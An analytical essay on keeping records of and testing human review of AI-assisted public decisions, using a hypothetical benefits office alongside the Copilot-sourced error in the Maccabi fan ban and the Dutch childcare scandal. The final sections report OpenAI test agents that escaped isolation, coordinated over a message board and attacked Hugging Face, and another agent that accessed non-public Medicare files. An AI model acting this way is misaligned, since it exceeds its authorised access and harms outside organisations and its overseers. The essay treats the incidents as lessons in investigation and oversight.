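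Running the same model again may not reproduce the output. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software usually picks among the likely candidates at random. Always picking the most likely one reduces the variation, but small rounding differences on the vendor's hardware can still change which of two close candidates is picked, and one different word early on can change everything after it. If the model searches the web, the pages may also have changed. The office therefore has to save the original output. Reruns can still be informative. If, hypothetically, 7 out of 20 new summaries dropped "on a good day", the office would learn that the model is prone to this error, though not why it happened in the original summary.

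When a model runs on a vendor's servers, the office sees only what it sent and what came back. The vendor may hold the hidden instructions, search results and intermediate steps, and may delete them on its own schedule. The office can route every request through its own server and keep a copy of each request and response, but it needs a contract to get the records the vendor holds.

Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute. A model generates its explanation as likely words, like any other text, so the explanation may not match the computation behind the original output. In experiments, researchers have put hints in questions and found models following a hint without mentioning it in their reasons. If the scoring system were a language model that explained its 0.31 by the walking distance, the office could change only the distance and run the claim several times. If the score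 barely moved, the stated reason would be doubtful. The explanation should be recorded as another output, and a caseworker shouldn't copy it into a refusal letter as the grounds for the decision.

### A six-part schema

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) examines which kinds of system produce enough evidence for a later investigation. Solozobov, an independent researcher who developed his ideas for fraud detection, distinguishes replaying a decision from evaluating it. The office could replay the score of 0.31 if it had the scoring model and its inputs. To evaluate the refusal, it would also need to know whether the right documents were available and whether the model suited this type of claim.

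His Decision Event Schema divides the record into six parts. *Context* covers the data available at the time, and *logic* covers the rules or model that processed it. The *boundary* is where the outcome changes, such as the benefits office's threshold of 0.5. *Quality indicators* include confidence scores. The *override record* shows when someone with authority intervened, and *temporal metadata* covers timing, order and protection against alteration.

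Solozobov then rates four kinds of system. In the table, "yes" means the system produces the evidence by design, and "partly" means the operator needs extra logging or analysis. "Opaque" means the evidence exists inside the system but nobody can extract it, and "no" means nobody can recover the evidence at all.

| Part | Rule engine | Machine learning with human review | Machine learning plus rules | Multi-agent AI |
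|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Logic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Opaque |
| Boundary | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Quality indicators | Yes | Partly | Partly | Opaque |
| Override record | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Temporal metadata | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Parts filled | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

A rule engine does well because its rules are readable and its thresholds are explicit. It falls short only on timing, because rules don't produce a chain of hashes. Adding rules to a machine learning model helps for the same reason. If the benefits office refuses claims below a fixed score, the threshold is at least written down. In a multi-agent system, each agent holds part of the context, and the outcome emerges from steps with no single boundary.

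One author made these judgements by analysis, without examining the logs of working systems. The count also gives no credit for "partly". If each "partly" earns half a point, the four systems score 0.92, 0.58, 0.75 and 0.17 out of 1, in the order of the table. The ranking stays the same, but machine learning with human review moves closer to the two systems above it and further from multi-agent AI. Multi-agent AI's zero in the original count applies only to systems in which an orchestrating agent splits up work among others, and a single agent with a fixed set of tools might do better.

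Some of the low ratings look too pessimistic. Solozobov gives multi-agent systems a "no" for overrides because their delegation chains don't limit each agent's mandate. Delegation tokens are meant to set such limits, so at least part of this gap seems to come from how people currently build the systems. His "opaque" rating for logic is harder to improve, because saving every message between agents still wouldn't reveal why a model wrote a given message.

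A terrible decision can also get a high rating. Robodebt averaged people's annual income, a simple rule that a rule engine could have recorded almost perfectly, including fortnightly earnings that people never had. Solozobov acknowledges that a trace records the data a system received, which may not be the data it should have received.

### The match that never took place

In 2025 an invented football match got into a police report in England, and MPs found out where it came from only after two hearings and a written correction. Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November. Birmingham City Council was responsible for the event's safety certificate and took advice from a Safety Advisory Group (SAG), to which the police contributed. The parliamentary report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) reconstructs what followed.

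West Midlands Police originally planned for away fans to attend. On 1 October one of its officers spoke by video to the Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was serious disorder. Nobody recorded the call. The officer turned his handwritten notes into an email and disposed of the notes.

The police briefed the SAG orally on 7 October, and the next day the commander in overall charge recommended that the group review whether away fans should attend. The SAG's chair asked for a clearer rationale. The commander replied on 10 October with a letter that included questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. On 16 October, after another oral briefing, the SAG decided that no Maccabi fans should attend.

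The Prime Minister publicly called this the wrong decision. The SAG arranged to reconsider it on 24 October, and its chair asked the police for written evidence. The police report stated that Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. The report contained other false or exaggerated claims about Maccabi fans, some of them AI-generated. The ban remained in place.

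On 1 December MPs asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the West Ham match. He attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that on 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that an officer had "basically Googled" Maccabi's previous matches. Six days later he wrote to correct himself, saying that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

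Guildford apologised and said he had honestly believed his January answer, which was based on advice. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, since nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing. But others in the force knew by then, and he had been asked directly about AI five weeks earlier. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He retired that month.

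The police watchdog, the IOPC, announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, along with three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

### Records that would have exposed the error

Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, examined about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews. His *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) lists eight inaccuracies in the written report of 24 October. Different records would have helped at different steps.

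| Step | Missing or inadequate record | What it could have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Call with Dutch police, 1 October | A recording, or the original notes | What the Dutch commanders actually said |
| Copilot search | The question, the full answer and any linked pages | Whether the match had any source besides Copilot |
| Letter of 10 October | A source beside each claim about Amsterdam | Which claims came from an AI search and which from Dutch police |
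| Report of 24 October | Sign-off by the force's intelligence unit for each item | That some material had bypassed the unit |
| Evidence to MPs | An edit history linking the sentence to the saved search | Copilot's role, before the first hearing |

The number of Dutch officers in Amsterdam shows how much information can be lost from a human conversation even when AI isn't involved. The police report put the number at 5,000. According to Cooke, the force's own records put the figure from the Dutch briefing at about 2,000, while the Dutch commanders told inspectors they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford later told MPs that the 5,000 was a "professional assumption". Without a recording or the notes, Cooke could not establish what the Dutch officers had said.

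The evidence suggests that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, which limits what official logging could have achieved. For example, a benefits office that routes its approved models through its own server would have no record there of a caseworker consulting a chatbot on a personal phone. A rule requiring a source for every claim would have been more likely to catch the error, because a writer asked to cite a page about the West Ham match might have discovered that none existed. Anyone could also have caught it by checking a list of past fixtures, without a provenance system.

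### What else drove the ban

The SAG decided on the ban before it received the claim about West Ham. Its members first saw the claim eight days later, in the report for the meeting that reconsidered the decision. The headline in Computing, which puts the AI error "behind" the decision, therefore overstates the error's role. The IOPC says the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the ban, which also fits poorly with the dates unless the IOPC means the decision to keep the ban.

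AI may still have had some influence before 16 October, because the commander's letter of 10 October already contained AI-sourced claims about Amsterdam. Cooke found that the oral briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, but thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban. No document could directly prove or disprove what the commanders had in mind.

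The police had other evidence, much of it serious. In early September they received intelligence that people in some local communities were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. Israeli teams had faced protests and disorder elsewhere in Europe, and the force wanted to avoid a repeat of the violence by Legia Warsaw fans in Birmingham in 2023. The deciding factor was its assessment of events in Amsterdam. The Dutch police agreed that they had told the force they would never want Maccabi to play there again, but explained that this was because of the disorder between Maccabi fans and local people, not only the fans' behaviour.

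Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had led the force to overstate the danger from Maccabi fans, and found no evidence that antisemitism played a part. The Home Affairs Committee agreed about the bias but could not rule out political pressure, noting that councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the SAG. A log of Copilot searches would have done little to answer these questions. Local Jewish representatives might have challenged the force's account, but the police did not consult them until after recommending the ban.

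Accurate times would have helped more, because the written case for the ban became longer and less accurate after the SAG had decided. Cooke also found that officers had made some important records long after the events. Dated records would have shown which evidence the SAG had on 16 October and which the police assembled later to defend the result. A benefits office has the same problem if it writes up its reasons for a refusal only after the claimant appeals.

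The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* reported that the misconduct investigation would cover officers' record keeping as well as the checks on the report. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reported that the inspectorate's final report called for a government review of how Britain arranges public safety at events.

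### How much to keep

A fuller record can do harm by exposing sensitive information. The police report of 24 October contained sensitive intelligence that Cooke says the force should have removed before sharing it, and someone then leaked the report to the media. In the benefits office, the text sent to the summary model would include the claimant's medical file. If the office logs that text in full, the log becomes a second store of medical records, possibly open to engineers who have no reason to read them.

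The office can reduce this risk by storing each document once, under strict access rules, and putting only a reference and a hash in the log. The office can then delete the document when its retention period ends without breaking the chain of hashes. But a plain hash of a short answer can reveal the answer. If a field can contain only "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches, so the office should add a secret random value before hashing.

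Detailed logs also track the caseworkers. A record of which files they opened and how long they spent on each could help a claimant show that nobody considered the evidence, but a manager could also use it to push for faster approvals. Staff who expect that may stop writing down their doubts, which are among the most useful parts of a decision record.

Storing the log is much easier than reading it. At an invented 5 megabytes per claim, 10,000 claims a month need 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. If each claim produces 30 log entries and each entry takes five seconds to read, reading a month's entries takes about 417 hours, the full working time of three caseworkers. Most entries will therefore go unread until someone appeals or an auditor picks the case, so the office should organise the log to make any one claim easy to find and follow.

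Solozobov allows lighter records in some cases and full ones in others, but the office has to choose before it knows which decisions will turn out to be wrong. If it saves the full record only when a claimant appeals, the tool results and version details may already be gone, and people who were wrongly refused but never appealed will have no full record. It would be safer to keep a full record of every refusal, reduction and stopped payment from the start. Routine awards could have a lighter record, but it should still include the inputs, the model version and the approval, because the office may later decide that an award was a mistake and ask for the money back.

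## Testing whether human review is real

A record of file 4411 can show that caseworker 7 approved the refusal at 10:04, but not whether she would have noticed if the letter had been wrong. To find that out, the office has to test its reviewers, preferably before it assures claimants or a court that a person checks every decision.

The main worry is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead a reviewer to accept wrong advice, as when a caseworker approves a refusal based on another claimant's earnings. It can also lead her to miss information that the system left out of its summary, such as a medical report.

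### Five conditions and how to test them

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and only seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defined the word precisely, but Green drew three conditions from them. Reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm's output.

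Green argued that the evidence gave little reason to expect people to oversee algorithms effectively, because they struggled to judge how accurate algorithms were, rejected good advice and followed bad advice. Green also argued that requiring oversight could do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security and making vendors and policymakers less accountable for flawed systems.

The three conditions leave out time and incentives, but even a competent reviewer with full authority can fail if given too little time or a badly chosen target. The benefits office could test its own review like this.

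| Condition | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Compare the time from opening a claim to approving it with the time a careful review takes | Many approvals within a minute |
| Access to the source material | Ask reviewers something that only the original document can answer | They answer from the summary |
| Power to depart from the output | Follow a sample of overrides through to the payment | A supervisor or the software restores the model's result |
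| Incentives | Read the targets, appraisals and disciplinary records | Staff who disagree with the model fare worse |
| Detection of errors | Insert drafts with known mistakes | Most of them go out approved |

Review time can rule out real review but can't confirm it. A caseworker who approved a claim after forty seconds can't have read a long medical file, but one who took twenty minutes may have been doing something else. Testing whether reviewers have the power to change a decision requires checking what happened after real overrides, because the payment agent may keep using the original score even when a reviewer clicks "disagree". The override rate is a poor test by itself, since reviewers have few reasons to disagree with a good model.

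The planted errors come closest to measuring what the office wants to know. They also test Green's condition about understanding, because a caseworker who knows where the summary model tends to fail should catch more of its mistakes. But they don't explain a bad result, so the office still needs the other four tests.

### What the experiments found

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. In an online experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to, with recommendations from an AI system that the researchers had programmed to be either fair or discriminatory.

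The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the unit behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. In this experiment, making the system fairer helped more than having a person oversee a biased one.

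In a University of Washington experiment, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal qualifications, so the researchers could tell when race was affecting the choice. Participants first chose without AI, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. One intervention reduced the bias by 13 per cent.

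Discrimination may be harder to notice than an ordinary mistake, because a single biased recommendation can look reasonable. The pattern appears only across many cases, so a caseworker who reviews one claim at a time can't see it. These results therefore don't establish that caseworkers would miss a wrong date or a missing medical report.

The effort required to disagree also affects whether reviewers correct ordinary mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. In the benefits office, approving a draft takes much less work than rejecting it. The office could reduce the difference by making caseworkers write a sentence of reasons either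 way, but this would slow down every correct approval.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed incorrect AI advice less often than members of the American public did, in 3.9 per cent of trials against 9.0 per cent. Cadets differ from the public in age, selection and training, so the comparison can't establish which of these helped. The public's 9.0 per cent is 143 out of a sample of 1,592, which appears to include people who received correct advice, so it doesn't mean that the public caught 91 per cent of the errors.

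Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. If an office tries to counter automation bias by telling staff to distrust the model, they may start overturning correct drafts.

Reviewers seem less prone to automation bias when they know the work and have a stake in it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the studies that found the bias also used experts on their usual work, but their evidence for it was much weaker. Five others paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so its exact counts are doubtful, but the pattern is plausible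 because people paid by the task have good reason to click quickly.

The information shown with a recommendation can also affect people's decisions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions in which explanations about fairness led to fairer results. The experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. That rate is hard to interpret alone, because people should agree more often with a more accurate system.

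Caseworkers in the benefits office are more like the experts in the survey than like online workers, which is some reason for optimism. But an expert with 1,000 claims a month may work like someone paid by the task. NERDS, a research group in Copenhagen, describes a 2026 recruiting study by Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers, who note that researchers have rarely compared the fairness of decisions by humans, by AI and by the two together. The office cannot learn from experiments on job applicants how well its own staff review disability claims.

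### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, expert officials reviewed real claims under poor conditions. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits agency used a risk classification model to score new and changed applications for childcare and rent benefits. Each month it sent the highest-scoring applications to staff for manual review. Staff always decided entitlement themselves, as the state secretary told parliament in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (2021).

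Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which relied on a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, reports that reviewers received no information about why the model had given a childcare benefit application a high score. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and the authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Reviewers who didn't know that an applicant's nationality had raised the score could not disregard its effect.

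Hiding the model's reasons can be reasonable when reviewers also don't know that a model has flagged the file, because they can then judge the evidence afresh. The Dutch reviewers knew that the file was under suspicion but not why, so they had a reason to look for faults and no way to check whether the suspicion was sound.

They also worked under strict rules. Until October 2019, if a parent had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution to the childcare costs, staff could treat the entire claim as unjustified and stop or reclaim the whole benefit. Even a reviewer who read every document carefully could therefore ruin a family by applying the rules. Amnesty International adds that the tax authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them an incentive to recover large sums whether or not the accusations were accurate.

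The agency's later study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), reports that the model selected almost 93,000 applications and that staff cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of them. That figure does not by itself prove that the model was good at finding faulty claims, because the outcome depended on the strict rules and the agency also used results from manual reviews to train the model. If a reviewer had wrongly stopped a benefit, the model could learn to flag similar families.

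For the same study, staff compared 1,200 files that the model selected with 1,200 from other checks, and two outside professors validated the design and results. The comparison showed no sign that reviewers treated the model's selections more harshly. Reviewers phoned the applicant or someone else involved, such as a childcare provider, in 140 of the model's files, compared with 83 of the others.

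This comparison is useful evidence against the idea that the model made reviewers unusually severe. It can't show whether a flag affects how people read a file, because reviewers also received the comparison files as high-risk cases, either for the amount of money involved or because a colleague had marked them. One of the two comparison groups also proved unsuitable. A better test would have mixed in ordinary applications without telling reviewers which were which.

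The study also did not reassess whether the decisions were correct. Among the 600 childcare files from the model, 67 had led to an objection or a request for revision, and the agency had accepted 46 of these. The researchers had chosen the files to represent different outcomes, so this rate can't be applied to all 93,000 selections. Still, it suggests that many of the contested decisions were wrong.

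The scandal, which brought down the Dutch government in January 2021, went beyond this model, as the agency had also pursued families through other fraud investigations. The model selected more than 80,000 people, all of whose cases went to manual review. By 2024, the authorities had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

An American lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns incentives for staff to agree with a model. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses the nH Predict program to estimate how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients and their families allege that the company used the program in place of doctors to deny them cover.

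The claim about incentives comes from the health news site STAT, which, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the program projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that would be a margin of less than five hours. The goal may have applied to the average across many patients, in which case staff could have kept one patient longer by discharging another sooner. Even then, staff who thought the program's estimates were generally too short would have struggled to act on that view.

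The company denies the central allegation. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage determinations, and that those decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the plan.

No court has decided who is right. A judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed, because the insurance documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, expressly left open whether the company used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It also cited a Senate investigation that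 found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the program in 2019. The timing fits the allegation, but a rise in denials can't show how any particular doctor reached a decision.

In May 2026 the court reset the deadlines for expert evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. The parties were still arguing about the pleadings in August (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

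The March order is still a helpful guide for testing a review process. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on how it appraises, pays and disciplines the staff who recommend care, as well as documents on whether anyone designed the program to replace doctors' decisions. The order covers the period before the program was introduced because a change in targets could be revealing. The benefits office could collect similar documents about its caseworkers in an afternoon, without a lawsuit.

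### Planting errors

To run a planted-error test, the benefits office could copy some closed claims, remove the names, and put a mistake in each draft. One summary might omit "on a good day", one letter might cite the wrong rule, and another might leave out a medical report that is in the file. Caseworkers would then receive the drafts among their ordinary work, with a block to stop any letter or payment from going out. Airport security services similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans.

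The result of such a test depends largely on which mistakes the office plants. Caseworkers will spot a misspelled name more often than a missing qualification, so an office can easily get a flattering figure by planting obvious mistakes. Copying real errors, including omissions, would be more honest. Appeals are one source of these, but they reveal only some of the errors. In the Dutch case, people lodged about 3,700 objections to the decisions on almost 93,000 selected applications, or roughly 4 per cent.

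The test also needs enough drafts. If caseworkers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, the true rate for the office probably lies between about 21 and 39 per cent. With ten drafts for each caseworker, someone who catches three could have a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. The test therefore gives a useful estimate for the office but almost no information about any one employee. Disciplining staff over the result would be unfair, and staff who feared that might start rejecting correct drafts to be safe.

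The office should therefore also count the correct drafts that reviewers reject. Suppose that 4 per cent of its 10,000 monthly drafts are wrong and that reviewers catch 30 per cent of those (all the figures for the office are invented). They correct 120 drafts. If they also spoil 1 per cent of the 9,600 correct drafts, they introduce 96 errors, so the month's review reduces the total by only 24.

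To establish the 4 per cent figure, experienced staff have to redo a random sample of claims from the original documents, without seeing the score or the draft. This is slow, but planted errors show the office only what share of errors its reviewers catch, not how many remain.

Telling staff that tests take place seems fair, but it may make them more careful, perhaps only for a while. The office should therefore repeat the test at unannounced times, including busy weeks. A test on a quiet Monday after a training course will measure review at its best, not the review claimants ordinarily get.

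### Every claim, or a quarter of them

If reviewers catch 30 per cent of the 400 wrong drafts, the office issues 280 wrong decisions every month with a caseworker's signature. The office could instead review fewer claims more thoroughly. Reviewing only 2,500 of the 10,000 would raise the time for each from 8.4 minutes to 33.6.

The comparison below assumes that a deeper review catches 80 per cent of errors, that reviewers don't introduce errors into correct drafts, and that choosing which claims to review takes no time. In the last column, the quarter of claims that the office selects contains 60 per cent of the errors.

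| | Every claim | Random quarter | Well-chosen quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Minutes per review | 8.4 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Wrong drafts among them | 400 | 100 | 240 |
| Errors caught | 120 | 80 | 192 |
| Wrong decisions that go out | 280 | 320 | 208 |
| Of these, with a reviewer's signature | 280 | 20 | 48 |

A random quarter of the claims would contain only 100 of the 400 errors, so even perfect reviewers would catch fewer than the 120 that hurried reviewers catch across all the claims. Deeper review catches more errors only if the share of all errors that fall in the selected claims, multiplied by the share of those that reviewers catch, exceeds 30 per cent. If reviewers catch 80 per cent, the selected claims must contain more than 37.5 per cent of the errors, or more than 150 of the 400.

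That seems achievable if the office knows where its models fail. It could select claims with long medical files, scores close to the threshold, or summaries that list missing documents. It should add some random claims, both to find out what the selection misses and to keep caseworkers from assuming a file on their desk is suspect. Caseworkers could also record a provisional view before seeing the score.

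The plan's weak point is the 7,500 claims that nobody reviews, which include 160 wrong decisions when the reviewed claims are well chosen. In the EU, the office would need a law permitting fully automated decisions on those 7,500 claims. Reviewing every refusal would at least protect the people with most to lose, but only if there are no more than 2,500 refusals a month. Wrongly low awards would still go out unreviewed. If no law permits fully automated decisions, the office has to review every claim properly. At twenty minutes per claim, that takes 200,000 minutes a month, the work of about 24 caseworkers instead of ten.

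Under the well-chosen plan, though, a signature is better evidence that someone studied the claim, and the office can be open about which decisions have no signature.

### A hearing and a name

Human review has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, argues that oversight relates to fairness as accountability and empathy as well as to the correction of bias. A claimant may want to explain her illness to someone before they decide, and to know whom to challenge afterwards. She may want this even if the caseworker is no better than the model at spotting mistakes, and an accurate refusal can still be unfair to her if nobody listened.

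This is a good reason to keep people involved even if planted-error tests go badly, but they would need to do different work. Approving a letter on a screen gives the claimant no hearing, and the letter can include a caseworker's name without offering a real point of contact. Humans decided the 1,200 sampled files from the Dutch model, but the reviewers had telephoned someone in only 140 of them and apparently never spoke to the family in most cases.

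An office could test these functions too by choosing twenty recent refusals, calling the number on each letter as the claimant would, and checking whether the person named can be reached and can discuss the case. It could also count how often something a claimant said changed the result. If that never happens in several hundred conversations, the office is probably hearing claimants only as a courtesy.

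An office that defends its reviewers on these grounds has to stop presenting them as a safeguard against errors, or it creates the false sense of security that Green warned about. It also has to find time for calls to claimants. A fifteen-minute call to each of 2,500 claimants takes 625 hours a month, about 45 per cent of the caseworkers' total hours. The call leaves 18.6 minutes for the medical file in a 33.6-minute review, and does not fit in an 8.4-minute one.

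## Reconstructing the chain after a failure

Reviewers will miss some wrong decisions, and the benefits office may first hear of one from the claimant. Suppose the claimant in file 4411 appeals against the refusal and attaches her own copy of the doctor's report, with the words "on a good day" underlined. The office then has to work backwards from the stopped payment to find which step went wrong and who had the power to decide.

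### The order of an investigation

The office should first preserve the evidence. It should suspend automatic deletion, copy its logs to storage that neither the agents nor their administrators can alter, and ask the vendor in writing to keep its own logs. This has to happen before anyone repairs the system, because restarting a machine or installing a new model release can erase what an investigator needs.

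Next, the investigator adjusts the logged times to a single clock. If the payment system's clock ran an hour slow, its log might show the stopped payment at 09:06, almost an hour before caseworker 7 approved the refusal at 10:04. Anyone who missed the error would conclude that the agent had acted before a human decided.

Once the events are in order, the investigator can identify the acting system, meaning the agent, model release and account behind the instruction to stop the payment. The investigator then traces the grants of authority back to a principal. In file 4411 they run from the payment agent to caseworker 7, from her to the head of the service under the delegation of March 2025, and from the head to the statute. Each grant must have been in force at the time and must have covered refusals. If the trail ends at an agent with no grant for what it did, there may have been no decision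 behind the action.

The last task is to find out which step changed the outcome. In file 4411, the summary is the obvious candidate, but a different threshold or a more careful approval might also have saved the claim. Logs record only what happened, so they can't show what would have happened if one step had been different. Testing that requires rerunning the chain with the suspected step altered to see whether the result changes.

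### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It could reconstruct more than 17,000 events from its logs but didn't know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

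OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held the other half of the evidence. According to its technical report on the incident, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, but at first nothing linked this to the attack. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account that OpenAI's agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Its investigators also found OpenAI's hostname and the same storage account. OpenAI concluded that its own agents had likely carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking abilities, and announced this the next day.

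The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, since two attackers can have the same stolen password. The hostname and the storage account made the match much stronger, because each company had found them in its own records. If OpenAI's staff had deleted the outside files without keeping copies, they might not have made the connection that day.

The human decision that mattered most is harder to identify. On 27 June, an alert had led OpenAI's responders to an earlier test in which agents were using an internal service to pass messages to one another. On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. This was one of several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the attack came from later runs, which began after OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Stopping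 the June run might not have prevented the attack, but keeping the tests suspended would have.

The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board when the tests resumed, although an internal team had noticed similar messages in May. The leaders apparently had the authority to act but lacked the information they needed. OpenAI now plans to clarify who decides whether to pause or end activity in such incidents, which suggests that this was unclear before.

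### Following the work from agent to agent

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators worked out which agents had done what by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The agents had chosen their own names, and METR at first mistook one of these names, "PHASEONE", for a stage of a project.

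One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the first agent. That agent had no authority to pass on, even though the assignments resemble a chain of delegation. OpenAI had set the agents a test and had not intended them to attack anyone. Tracing the assignments therefore shows who organised the work, but the agents' authority came from OpenAI and never covered the attack.

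The choice of records also affected what METR could learn. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On METR's last visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, selected because the agent had interacted with the main message board. The second set was better for estimating how many agents took part, since it could include agents that used the board but stayed out of the attack. A benefits office that pulls only the files of claimants who complained has the same problem METR had with the first set.

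### A breach that the agency had not noticed

In the second incident, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had not noticed. Its only information came from OpenAI, which was slow to provide it.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and took another four days to confirm the vulnerability.

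Mixing time zones can add a day to the calculated delay. Information Age reports that the breach happened at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in UTC. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* gives 18 June for the breach and 10 September for the email. The first date is right in UTC and the second in Australian time, so subtracting one from the other gives 84 days instead of 83.

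At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thought it better to tell those affected even with partial information.

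Telling affected parties early seems right for investigations generally, because they may hold evidence that is about to disappear. An agency that kept web logs for only sixty days would have had none left from June to compare with OpenAI's account. The benefits office should likewise write to claimants as soon as it has good reason to suspect the summary model, without waiting for the reruns. Claimants may have their own copies of medical reports, and their appeal deadlines may be running out.

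Reviewing old records is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to go through about 50 petabytes of data, a million times the 50 gigabytes that the benefits office would log in a month. Monitoring agents as they work is faster. It allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

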